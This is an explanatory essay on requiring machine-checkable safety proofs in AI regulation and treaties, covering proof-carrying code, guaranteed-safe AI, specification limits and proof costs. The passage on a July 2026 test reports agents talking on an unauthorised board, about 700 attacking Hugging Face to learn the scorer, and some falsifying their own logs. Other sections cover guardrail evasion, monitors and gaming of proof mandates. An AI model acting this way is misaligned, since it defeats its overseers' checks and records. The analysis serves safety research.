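# Machine-checkable safety proofs in AI regulation and international agreements

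## What a machine-checkable safety proof is, and the proposal to require one

A machine-checkable safety proof is a mathematical proof that a computer system meets a stated safety requirement, written in a formal language so that another program can check every step. Such proofs are part of formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of hardware and software. Since 2023 a group of AI researchers has argued that the most capable AI systems should run, or take consequential actions, only with such a proof. The physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro set out the best-known version of this proposal in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). Governments could require the proofs from developers, and states that distrust one another could use them to check compliance with an agreement on AI.

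### A program that cannot overspend

Suppose a company lets a program buy supplies from a budget of $100. The program keeps a running total, *spent*, which starts at 0. Each request has a price *p*, a non-negative whole number of dollars. If *spent* + *p* is at most 100, the program pays *p* and adds it to *spent*. Otherwise, it refuses the request.

The specification is the precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Here it reads: the sum of all payments never exceeds 100, whatever requests arrive and in whatever order. Testers could try thousands of sequences of requests and would still leave infinitely many untried. A proof covers them all:

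1. Before the first request, the payments add up to 0 and *spent* is 0. So the payments equal *spent*, and *spent* is at most 100.
2. Suppose both facts hold before some request. If the test passes, the payments and *spent* both rise by *p*, so they stay equal, and the test has just established that the new total is at most 100. If the test fails, nothing changes.
3. Both facts therefore hold after every request, however many arrive.

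A proof checker is a small program that reads such an argument in formal notation, confirms that each line follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule, and accepts or rejects the whole. Real processors typically store whole numbers in 64 bits, and a sum that reaches 2^64 wraps round to zero. With *spent* at 60, a request for 2^64 − 10 dollars produces a sum of 50, which passes the test, and the program pays out the requested amount. Most human readers would accept step 2, but a checker that has the rules of machine arithmetic rejects it, because the test no longer establishes what the proof needs. Changing the test to "*p* is at most 100 − *spent*" repairs the program, and the checker then accepts the proof.

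The guarantee extends exactly as far as the specification. This program could still spend the whole $100 on confetti.

### Why finding a proof is hard and checking one is cheap

Finding the budget proof required noticing that the payments always equal *spent*, but checking it requires no such insight. Tegmark and Omohundro describe the difference as one of search. A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with length. If each extra symbol doubles the candidates, a 40-symbol proof is one of about a trillion strings, while a checker only has to read 40 symbols. Splitting the problem into two 20-symbol halves cuts the search to about two million strings, which is why good provers, human or machine, look for intermediate steps. Tegmark and Omohundro's example of a checker, for the proof language Metamath, is 300 lines of Python, and its running time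 grows only in proportion to the length of the proof.

Better search cannot remove the difficulty entirely. *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix* explains that, for most programming languages, most interesting questions about a program's behaviour are undecidable, meaning that no single algorithm can answer them for every program. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) notes that such results ended hopes of a fully general "proof machine", and that writing formal proofs long took enormous human effort. The problem is less severe because nobody needs a method that works for every program. The author of a particular program usually knows why it works, and so is better placed to write the proof than a customer or regulator who starts without that knowledge.

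A proof's validity depends on its steps, so it doesn't matter whether it was written by a careful engineer, a competitor, or an AI system that its own developers suspect of deceiving them. Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write both the code and the proof, but never the checker. Users of Lean, a language for writing programs and machine-checkable proofs, already work this way. MIT course notes describe everything outside Lean's small core checker, including AI-generated code, as "untrusted search". The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein (2026) gives the example of textbook proofs that a language model translated for HOL Light, a checker that has held up under unusually intense audits.

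Proofs from a hostile author need extra checks. The manual page *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from attempts to mislead. For high-risk cases, among which it lists "unaligned AI", the trusted party writes the theorem statement itself. A separate tool then builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment, replays it outside, and confirms that it proves that theorem rather than an easier one. The checker itself can also have flaws. In July 2026, according to the release notes for *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), Lean's developers fixed a flaw that let a malicious program running alongside the core checker make it accept a proof of any statement, true or false. Patrick Hulin had found the flaw with the help of an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It did not affect the recommended procedure for hostile proofs, but it shows that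 even a small, heavily used checker can be wrong.

### Necula's proof-carrying code

The idea of shipping software with a proof of its safety dates from the 1990s and first addressed a much more modest problem than AI safety. Some applications run faster if part of their code runs inside the kernel, the part of an operating system with full access to the machine, but one bad instruction there can corrupt the whole system. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996), George Necula and Peter Lee of Carnegie Mellon University proposed that the kernel's designers publish a safety policy and let any application install code that comes with a proof that it follows the policy. They called this proof-carrying code.

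Their test case was the packet filter, a short program that inspects each message arriving from the network and decides whether to pass it to an application. The policy allowed a filter to read only the message and a small scratch area of memory, to write only to the scratch area, and to jump only forwards, which rules out endless loops. A standard routine works backwards through the filter's machine instructions and turns them into one logical formula. If the formula is true, no instruction can break the policy. The author of the filter proves the formula and attaches the proof. The kernel then computes the formula afresh from the code it has received and checks that the attached proof proves that formula. Altering the code on the way will almost certainly change the formula so that the proof no longer fits, and an altered filter is accepted only if it is still safe.

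Necula and Lee wrote four filters by hand in assembly language. The theorem prover took 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof when it needed no human help. The kernel checked a proof in 1 to 3 milliseconds, using a checker of about five pages of C. The filters ran roughly ten times faster than standard filters, which an interpreter checks at every step. For the one filter whose break-even point they plotted, the time saved by running faster had made up for the time spent on checking after 1,200 messages, a little over a second of traffic on the university's network.

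These programs were tiny, with 8 to 47 instructions and no loops. The authors called their theorem prover "admittedly a toy", and it sometimes got stuck until a programmer added a new fact about arithmetic. They considered automating proof-writing one of the most serious obstacles to practical use. They also noted that a policy could cover more than memory, such as control over resource use, which is similar to the budget example.

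Necula's follow-up paper, *Proof-Carrying Code*, compares the method with the usual alternative, a cryptographic signature from a trusted supplier. A signature establishes who made the code, but even trusted people make mistakes and occasionally act maliciously. With a proof, the recipient needs to trust only the checker and the soundness of the policy.

### The 2023 proposal

Proof-carrying code never became a common way to distribute software. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, brought it into the debate on AI law with *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), submitted to a US Senate subcommittee that July. Russell worried that someone would deliberately run a dangerous system, and that policing the spread of software is close to impossible. High-end chips, however, come from very few factories, so the hardware could do the checking. Russell wanted to replace present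 machines, which run anything not known to be malicious, with machines that run only software known to be safe. The hardware might at first check only for an authorised producer's signature, and later require each piece of software to carry its own proof of safety.

Tegmark and Omohundro built a whole programme on this two months later, with its own vocabulary:

- A *provably compliant system* is any system that provably meets a formal specification. It can be hardware, software, a social arrangement or a combination.
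- *Proof-carrying code* is, in their usage, software that can output on demand a proof that it meets its specification.
- *Provably compliant hardware* is hardware that provably meets a specification, such as a chip that refuses code without an accepted proof.
- A *provable contract* is a formal rule, enforced by secure hardware, that lets an action go ahead only after a check of compliance.
- A *provable meta-contract* governs how people may create or change other provable contracts, for example by a vote.

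AI would discover useful algorithms and then re-implement them as proof-carrying code. A worldwide industry standard would stop powerful hardware from running any other code. Humans, with AI assistance, would keep control of the specifications.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the deployed systems will mostly not be neural networks, which look too messy inside to verify. They concede that this expectation is controversial. They argue that neural networks are good at learning, but that ordinary code could do the same work once the learning is over. In a talk that December, *Provably Safe AI* (2023), Tegmark described a small demonstration in which a neural network learned to add binary numbers, an automated tool extracted the method as Python code, and a verification language called Dafny confirmed that the code adds any two numbers correctly. Tegmark called it a toy example, and doing the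 same for a language model would be far harder. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, so a strict demand for proofs about the systems themselves would stop all of them.

Their paper also offers the less drastic option of letting a system stay inscrutable if it has to supply a proof for each action it recommends. I think this option matters more for policy in the near term. In the budget example, a black-box AI could decide what to buy while a small, proved program approves the payments. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar approach called proof-carrying output, where an AI system returns an answer together with a machine-checkable proof.

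Tegmark and Omohundro model their proposed law on drug approval. A company may not market a drug in the United States until it satisfies experts at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug meets safety standards. The developer of a potentially harmful AI system would likewise have to show compliance before deploying it. Enforcement would differ from drug approval in that every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware would be legally required to ensure that the hardware does not run code without a proof of compliance. The two also expect the rule to make AI companies pay for safety research, just as the FDA's existence makes drug companies pay for clinical trials.

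The comparison with drug regulation works for the burden of proof but much less well for the kind of proof, because drug companies submit trial statistics rather than theorems. Tegmark's proposal in the talk was closer to real drug regulation. He proposed outlawing artificial general intelligence that lacks at least "quantitative safety bounds".

Testing an AI system can reveal problems but cannot establish that none remain. Tegmark and Omohundro make the stronger claim that any safety property without a proof has a flaw that a capable enough adversary could find.

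### World model, specification, verifier

The budget proof has a gap that no checker would notice. If the bank adds a fee to each payment, more than $100 leaves the account while the proof remains perfectly valid, because it concerns the program and not the bank. Seventeen researchers, including Russell, Tegmark, Omohundro and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, made this gap part of their framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues. A "guaranteed safe" system, in their definition, needs three components:

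- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. The bank's fees would go here.
- The specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a guarantee, ideally a proof that anyone can audit, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

For a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA, the world model would relate molecular structure to disease. The specification would require the system to reject sequences that could be used to make pathogens, and the verifier would have to show that the risk from an accepted sequence stays below a set bound.

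The guarantee need not be absolute. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for humans to read and check. Ad hoc testing is level 1, and automated attempts to provoke failures are level 4. Level 9 is a sound upper limit on the probability of failure, and includes the case where a formal proof shows that this probability is zero. They regard only levels 8 to 10 as strong.

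The proof holds only relative to the world model, so the paper estimates how errors in the model reduce confidence in the result. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering *n* steps justifies confidence of at least (1 − ε)^*n* that the specification will hold in reality. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that figure is about 37 percent after a thousand steps. The authors reply that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit enough for a regulator to dispute. That seems right to me, though the proof is still only as reliable as the least certain science behind the model.

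### Fast takeoff, and two uses in governance

Interest in proofs comes partly from the possibility of a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far superhuman within months or less. Developers usually learn what is unsafe by releasing a system and fixing what breaks, but in a fast takeoff the first serious failure might involve a system that nobody can fix or switch off. A proof gives assurance before the system first runs, and it covers situations that no tester thought to try, provided they fall within the proof's world model.

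Governments could require such proofs domestically through a proof mandate, a legal duty to supply a machine-checkable proof of compliance before an AI system runs, reaches the market or acts. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), prepared for a Senate forum that December, Russell acknowledged that "safe" is still too vague a requirement. He suggested starting with proofs that a system will not do certain clearly unacceptable things, such as copying itself, breaking into other computers or revealing classified information.

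The other use is between states. A government that doubts a rival's word could check the rival's proof against a specification both had agreed on. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to the nuclear treaties that countries ratified largely because each could verify what the others were doing.

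## Choosing the claim that must be proved

A proof mandate has to name the claim that developers must prove. Russell conceded that "safe" is too vague for this purpose, and "formally verified" is no better. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants to abolish the phrase "formally verified software" because people only verify particular properties of a particular system. Anyone who announces a proof should also list its assumptions. The table lists the assumptions behind five claims that a regulator could demand, ordered from easiest to hardest to state.

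| Claim | What it takes for granted | Harm it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| **No memory errors.** Version 4.2 of this file server never reads or writes outside its own memory, whatever input arrives. | The formal description of the programming language and processor is right, and the server really runs version 4.2. | Stolen passwords, harmful use of normal functions, flaws in every other program. |
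| **Isolation.** No data passes between this test environment and any outside machine except through two listed channels. | The description of the environment includes every route that data could take. | Anything harmful that travels through the two channels or happens inside. |
| **Limits on actions.** The agent pays out no more than $100 in total and contacts only the addresses on this list. | Every action passes through the program that enforces the limits. | Harm from permitted actions, alone or in combination. |
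| **Bounded risk.** According to this world model, the chance that an accepted DNA order yields a virus able to infect humans is below one in a million. | The world model is right about the biology. | Other kinds of biological harm, and anything the model omits. |
| **No deception.** This neural network never tries to make a user believe something false. | Someone can define "tries", "believe" and "false" in terms of the numbers inside the network. | Honest help with a harmful project. |

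This ranking concerns only the wording, and a one-line claim about a large program can still take years to prove.

### Claims about software

A program with a memory error reads or writes outside the storage set aside for it, which can let an attacker read passwords or take over the machine. The claim that a program has no such errors is easy to state because it is the same for every program, so nobody has to define what the program is for. *Specifications Don't Exist*, by Mike Dodds of the verification company Galois (2025), uses it as an example of a simple specification. The Rust programming language comes with a tool that enforces this specification. A program that stays within the safe part of Rust will not make memory errors, whatever else it does.

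According to Dodds, the most useful specifications use fairly simple mathematics and help people reason about the system. They describe what happens at a clear boundary between the system and everything else. Designers and users agree on them, and they change little when the system changes. Compilers, cryptographic libraries and the small cores of some operating systems have specifications like this, and these are the areas where formal verification has succeeded.

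For most software, though, Dodds thinks a precise and coherent specification is probably impossible, not just unwritten. Dodds imagines aliens who will destroy humanity unless it delivers a formally verified version of GCC, a large and widely used compiler, within a year. That would be enormously expensive, but researchers know how to approach it because they have already verified another compiler. If the aliens ask for a verified web browser instead, nobody can start, because nobody can say in formal terms what a browser is supposed to do. Keles makes a similar point by comparing software to a car. Engineers can say exactly what the engine should do, but no formula describes a good seat, and Keles argues that software also becomes harder to specify formally as it gets closer to the user.

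Regulators can require proof that a browser makes no memory errors without specifying everything else the browser should do, but they can't treat that proof as evidence that the browser is safe in general.

Isolation is a little harder to state. It has the clear boundary that Dodds looks for, but somebody has to list everything that crosses it. Two programs without a network connection may still share a disk, or a processor whose delays reveal what the other program is doing. Tegmark and Omohundro call it "quite easy" to write a specification that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. Such a specification is easy to word, but it would still be met if a thief copied the files using a stolen password, because the password is a valid credential.

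Limits on actions raise the same problem repeatedly. A cap of $100 on each payment allows ten payments of $100, so the budget program keeps a running total. A specification can include such totals, but only for quantities that somebody thought to track. Some of the limits Russell suggested also need definitions. A rule that an AI system must not copy itself has to specify whether a routine backup counts as a copy, and whether a new network trained to imitate the old one does.

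The wording of a limit matters too. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) compares three rules that a gatekeeper might apply to a program: never perform a forbidden action, never let the published output depend on a secret, and eventually answer every request. Anyone who watches the program for long enough will catch every breach of the first rule, but not every breach of the other two, because an observer cannot tell an output that has stopped from one that is slow, or a request that will never be answered from one that is still waiting. A deadline solves this problem, because a breach of "answers every request within ten seconds" is visible after ten seconds. A regulator who wants an AI system to obey a shutdown command should therefore write a number of seconds into the claim instead of the word "eventually".

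### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Even a simple claim can be mistranslated into formal language. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec* that a checker confirms only that a theorem follows from certain definitions and assumptions. The theorem is informative about a real program only if the formal model also matches the code and the theorem expresses what people wanted.

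AI systems now write many of these models and theorems, and both kinds of mismatch are common. In one test, researchers asked Anthropic's model Claude for a formal description of how Etcd, a database that runs on several computers, keeps those computers in agreement. Etcd uses a published method called Raft. Claude largely reproduced the description in the Raft paper's appendix, which passed every check but bore little resemblance to Etcd's actual code. Across leading AI models, such descriptions scored close to 100 percent on syntax and about 46 percent on agreement with the code.

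Tolmach and Klaus illustrate the other mismatch with an example from algebra. Researchers gave an AI translator a deliberately false statement: if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The translator turned the statement into formal language but declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, and in logic anything follows from a condition that never holds, so the false statement became a provable theorem. In another study, 89.5 percent of the formal statements an AI agent produced passed the computer's check for form, but only 60.5 percent meant the same as the original.

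A developer under a proof mandate would have an incentive to produce this kind of theorem, as would an AI system trained to get proofs accepted. One simple defence is for regulators to ask for a concrete example that satisfies every assumption in the theorem, which would have exposed the trick with *x* at once. Another is to run the formal model and the real program on the same inputs and compare the results. Tolmach and Klaus recommend this comparison as an easy way to catch errors, though it proves nothing about untested inputs. A stronger remedy is to derive the model from the code with a fixed translation program, ideally one that has been proved correct.

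### Dickson's objections about the physical world

Proving a bound on the risk of harm requires a model of the world as well as the software. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that anyone can build a world model good enough for the dangers that matter most. Proofs apply to systems of symbols, and physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules that a prover could use.

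Dickson illustrates what proofs achieve today with the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to show that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs. Their proof did not cover the landing itself or a short circuit in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20 percent of the risk to programming. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50 percent to about 40 percent.

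Dangerous DNA is a much harder case. Dickson argues that a precise prediction of whether a new virus would harm people requires simulating the virus and a whole human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need starting data that we don't have. A multi-year project at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Dickson also argues that if proofs that a drone will never hurt anyone, or that a DNA synthesiser cannot make smallpox, were anywhere near practical, some would already exist, because they would be worth a great deal of money even without advanced AI.

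Nora Ammann, a co-author of the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, wrote *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) to answer Dickson and other critics. Ammann argues that a world model can be accurate without being exact through sound overapproximation, which means that the model includes every outcome that could really happen and some that couldn't. If no outcome in the model is harmful, no real outcome is harmful either, even though the model doesn't predict which one will occur. For example, a model that only sets an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature can be right without complete data on the starting conditions.

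For viruses, this replaces the simulated body with a much smaller calculation. A checker would go through each pair of one viral protein and one protein on the surface of human cells, and work out whether the pair could let the virus in. If no pair can, the virus cannot infect people. Ammann accepts that the test would also reject some useful gene therapies, since these have to enter cells too.

The reply works for viruses, but it does so by narrowing the claim. Dickson also mentions that somebody could use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a harmful sequence into human cells. The test for viral entry would miss this, and it would also miss a toxin or a crop disease. Each of these threats would need its own claim and its own model.

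Omohundro narrowed the claim further in reply to another critic, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who values formal verification but complains in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that many papers claim too much for it. Omohundro answered that a biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would establish only that the synthesiser makes nothing else. He said the proposal never involved a machine working out which sequences are safe. This replaces a bound on risk with a limit on actions, which is far easier to state. The board must still judge the biology, and the proof does not show whether its judgement is right.

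In a reply to Dickson, Omohundro argues that science does have the rules, because the known laws of particle physics and gravity already cover everything in ordinary experience. This does not help much with Dickson's virus, because nobody can compute from those laws what happens in a single human cell over a year, let alone in a whole body.

The dispute is also about how much the proponents promise. Dickson takes them to want guaranteed failure rates of zero. Agustin Martinez Suñe objected that the specification in Dalrymple and colleagues may itself be a probability of harm. Ammann gives the example of proving that a component has at most a 1 percent chance of exceeding 15°C. The correction is fair, but Dickson's main point still holds, because a wrong world model can invalidate a 1 percent bound as easily as a guarantee of zero.

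Ammann's defence against wrong models is a monitor that keeps running after the proof is done. It compares incoming data with the model's predictions and hands control to a cautious backup system when the two diverge. In one version, a powerful AI system runs the plant, with a simple controller as backup. A checker predicts the plant's state a couple of steps ahead, and the simple controller takes over if the AI is about to take the plant beyond the point from which that controller could recover. This removes the need to prove anything about the AI's behaviour over months. The approach works for a power grid, which has safe states to return to. It helps much less with DNA, because a backup controller can't recall a virus after it has been released.

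The guarantee holds only if the world model is right, and monitoring checks for signs that it isn't. A commenter on Ammann's essay overlooked this in arguing that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. The commenter's other objection, that it is "risible" to claim useful overapproximations are feasible, is more serious. Ammann's own list of suitable uses consists of well-understood areas such as electrical grids and supply chains, and excludes chatbots and problems that depend on what individual people do. Ammann also assumes an AI system that cannot discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone, since such a system could act outside any model that humans had written. Within those limits, a regulator can reasonably ask for a bound on risk.

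### Deception, and the limits of filters

Tegmark and Omohundro write that anyone who wants to be sure that an AI system never lies should run only versions that provably obey that requirement, but they don't say how to write the requirement down. Any definition would have to identify what the network treats as true, what its statement means and what the listener will conclude from it. Testing for literally false statements isn't enough because, as Dickson notes, a genuine photograph can mislead when someone presents it out of context. A commenter on Ammann's essay asked how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or a specification that an AI system will not exploit human psychology, and neither exists. "Never deceives" falls far short of Dodds's criteria for a usable specification because people disagree about what it covers and it has no clear boundary.

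Ammann proposes to contain a system that might be dishonest and still get useful work out of it, rather than to prove that it is honest. One method limits how much the system can communicate. If the AI must supply an answer, a proof that the answer is correct and a proof that no other answer is, it can only give that answer or decline. That choice carries at most one bit of information, too little for a hidden message. Few practical questions have exactly one right answer, and Ammann would allow for more than one. With 1,024 acceptable answers, the choice among them could carry 10 bits.

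Companies currently rely on guardrails, which are the filters, policies and monitors that stop a chatbot or agent from responding to forbidden requests. In June 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, meaning an input designed to get round them. The proof comes from its scientist Apostol Vassilev. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some truths unproved. The argument runs as follows:

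1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because an attacker can always lengthen one by adding harmless text.
2. Only finitely many computer programs are at most *n* bits long, and each prints at most one prompt. So for infinitely many forbidden prompts it is true that no program of *n* bits or fewer prints them.
3. Suppose that a checker could confirm this fact for some prompt. A program could then search through all prompts and all proofs until the checker accepted one, and print that prompt.
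4. The search program has to contain the number *n*, which takes only about log₂ *n* bits, plus a fixed amount of code. For large *n* it is therefore much shorter than *n* bits, yet it prints a prompt that no such short program can print. This is a contradiction, so the checker never confirms the fact.

A second theorem extends the result to real systems, which accept prompts of limited length.

The uncheckable truths in this proof concern how far a prompt can be compressed, whereas a guardrail decides whether to block the prompt. A filter that refused every prompt would be useless, but no attack would get past it, and the same uncheckable truths would exist. So the theorem does not by itself establish that some forbidden prompt gets through every set of guardrails. NIST's practical advice, which has better support from experience, is to search constantly for new attacks, make continual updates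 and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. Vassilev cites tests from 2025 in which prompt attacks on AI agents succeeded nearly every time, and many attacks exploit the ambiguity of ordinary language.

A proof mandate should therefore avoid claims that depend on sorting free text by its meaning. Claims about actions don't have this weakness. For example, the budget program will not pay out more than $100, even if someone persuades the agent to request more.

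### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

A recent incident can be used to compare the five claims. In July 2026 OpenAI ran a large test of its AI agents' hacking skills and intended to keep the agents isolated from one another. Two researchers from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research later investigated, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

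Proving that one particular program has no memory errors would have closed at most one route, and hundreds of cooperating agents can try many. Proving that the agents were isolated from each other would have been much more relevant. OpenAI already wanted that isolation and presumably believed it was in place. To prove it, the company would have had to list every service that two agents could both reach and show that none could carry a message between them. The attempt would either have failed, which would have been a useful warning, or have forced OpenAI to close the channel.

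A limit on actions could have stopped the attack on Hugging Face even with the message board in place, if a separate program had enforced a list of permitted addresses and the agents could not alter it. OpenAI would really have wanted to enforce "Do not cheat on the test", but nobody can write that as a formal rule.

A bound on risk would have been only as reliable as its assumptions about cooperation. Suppose each agent, working alone, had a one in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. With 1,200 independent agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 11 percent. Once the agents share a message board, all of them can use what one discovers, and a world model that assumed they were isolated would have left this out.

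Some agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found that they succeeded, always on a small scale, in about 7 percent of the transcripts evaluated. A proof that the agents never deceive would have ruled this out, if anyone could state that claim precisely. It would have been much simpler to prove that every command an agent runs appears unaltered in a log that the agent cannot write to, and this would have covered the same harm. Regulators may often be able to replace a claim about what an AI system intends with one about what the software and hardware around it allow it to do.

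### The argument from Gödel's completeness theorem

All five claims could also rest on weaker evidence, such as tests or expert judgement. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that only a proof is enough. They base the argument on Gödel's completeness theorem, a different result from the incompleteness theorem that Vassilev uses. The completeness theorem says that if a statement is true in every mathematical structure where a set of axioms holds, it can be proved from those axioms. A statement that can't be proved is therefore false in at least one of those structures. Tegmark and Omohundro add that even the largest computers have a finite number of states. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful AI system may well find.

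Given a complete description of a finite machine, one could in principle determine whether it always satisfies a property by listing every state it can reach. Either some state on the list violates the property, or the list is a proof that none does.

The list can be too long to write down. A machine with just 300 bits of memory, enough for about 37 letters, has 2^300 possible states, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. Shorter proofs often exist, like the three-step proof for the budget program, but nothing guarantees one. Pérez-Acle proves a related limit for rules that cover only a program's first *T* steps. A checker can always decide whether a program complies by running it, but any checker that is always right must take nearly *T* steps on some programs. So a property may hold and have a proof that nobody can ever write down, in which case the lack of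 a known proof is no sign of a flaw.

An incomplete description can also make a true safety claim unprovable. Suppose the axioms for the budget program leave out the fact that *spent* starts at 0. The spending limit then has no proof, because the remaining axioms also fit a machine on which *spent* starts at −50 and the payments reach $150. The theorem correctly implies that some structure violates the limit, but the real machine never does. This is normal for a world model, because every description of a laboratory or a city leaves things out. The violation implied by the theorem may be a real danger, or it may only reflect a gap in the description.

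The argument also fails for programs with no limit on time or memory. Pérez-Acle describes a program that checks each even number above 2 and performs a forbidden action only if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which remains unproved, states that no such number exists. If the conjecture is true but has no proof from the axioms in use, then the program is safe but nobody can prove that from those axioms. By the completeness theorem, there is still a structure in which the program performs the forbidden action, but that structure contains infinitely large "numbers" that no real computer will reach by counting.

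Omohundro reasonably answers examples like this by arguing that engineers can design systems so that proofs are possible, and that a complex system is unlikely to be safe by accident. Pérez-Acle's simulations, which included 2.2 million random programs, fit this answer, since the hard cases come mostly from programs that someone built to be hard. This supports a more modest conclusion than Tegmark and Omohundro's. A missing proof doesn't show that a system is dangerous, but it is a good reason not to rely on the system when a capable adversary may be looking for flaws.

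A regulator that acts on that conclusion will turn away some safe systems. More detailed rules won't prevent this, because Pérez-Acle also proves that any sound rulebook of *n* bits leaves out some compliant program of about *n* bits. The regulator can, however, have a checkable list that includes every program it is obliged to admit and none that it must refuse. Programs in between may be safe, but the regulator is not obliged to admit them. In practice, the obligation could cover programs that follow an approved design and are submitted with a proof. A developer whose safe program falls outside the obligation would have to redesign the program until a proof is possible.

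## The cost and speed of producing proofs

Until very recently, almost nobody could have afforded to comply with a proof mandate. The standard example of the effort required is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) describes a kernel of about 8,700 lines of C and a proof of about 200,000 lines in the proof language Isabelle. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 11 went into seL4 itself and 9 into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse.

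That works out to 23 lines of proof for each line of C, and about 435 lines of verified C per person-year. At the same rate, a million-line program would need about 2,300 person-years, or more if the difficulty grew faster than the length. Klein and colleagues expected that a second kernel of the same kind would need only about 6 person-years of proof. At that rate, the million-line program would need roughly 700 person-years.

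The proof was a strong result for the money. It established functional correctness, which means that the kernel's C code never does anything its specification doesn't allow. The specification describes what every request to the kernel should do, so the proof also rules out crashes and memory errors. About 8 of the 11 person-years went into proving that a detailed design matched the abstract specification, and fewer than 3 into proving that the C matched the design. Most of the labour therefore went into reasoning about how the kernel works, which AI systems have now begun to do.

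### Claude's proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest test so far of AI-written proofs about existing software. Anthropic and the verification company Theorem used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to prove properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse.

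Its method starts from fuzzing, a form of testing that feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs and waits for it to crash. Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this continuously for widely used open-source software. Each fuzz test is a short program that passes arbitrary bytes to one entry point of a library. The team turned such tests into theorems:

1. They took the test and its library as a single compiled program for RISC-V, a processor design with a fairly simple set of instructions.
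2. They stated the theorem: for every input smaller than 64 megabytes, this program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. An assertion is a condition that a programmer has written into the code and expects always to hold.
3. Claude wrote a proof in the language Rocq, and Rocq's own proof checker compared it with the theorem.

The proof covers every input below 64 megabytes, or around 2 to the power of half a billion inputs. The approach also avoids much of the trouble with specifications, because the library's developers had already written the tests.

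According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Anthropic's work took a few weeks and produced proofs for 239 entry points. Anthropic also published specifications for programs that it could not prove safe, so the result does not show that the method works on every library.

Accounts of the proofs' total length disagree. Keles puts it at a billion lines of Rocq, while Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) gives the figure in its title. The smaller figure fits the other details much better. *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), from the Russian technology news site OpenNET, also gives 180 million lines and adds that a program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000. At that length, 239 programs would need about 143 million lines, which is roughly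 consistent with 180 million. A billion lines would mean an average of more than 4 million per program.

OpenNET reports that the attempt to prove the libraries safe also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One, in the XML-reading library libexpat, let certain inputs overflow a memory buffer. Proof attempts find bugs like this because a prover who gets stuck has usually reached a step that fails for some input, and that input may reveal a bug. Claude wrote patches for the bugs it found, but a proof about a patched library doesn't help users who keep running the old version.

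The guarantee has other limits. The theorem assumes that each program runs as a single thread (one sequence of instructions) with a fixed amount of memory, and that Linux behaves in a particular way. It doesn't cover libraries loaded while a program runs, or hardware faults. It covers only the entry points that someone had written a fuzz test for.

### Why seL4 remains the stronger result

The seL4 team produced about 10,000 lines of proof per person-year, while Claude produced 180 million lines in weeks. Lines are a poor measure of achievement, though, because AI systems write long proofs. Claude needed about 33 lines for each machine instruction, and one line of C usually compiles to several instructions.

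More importantly, the theorems establish different things. seL4's proof establishes functional correctness, and the absence of crashes is a fairly small consequence of that. A library that decompresses photographs could turn every one into a black rectangle and still satisfy a theorem about normal exits, unless one of the assertions compared the output with the original, whereas a kernel with an equivalent fault would fail seL4's specification.

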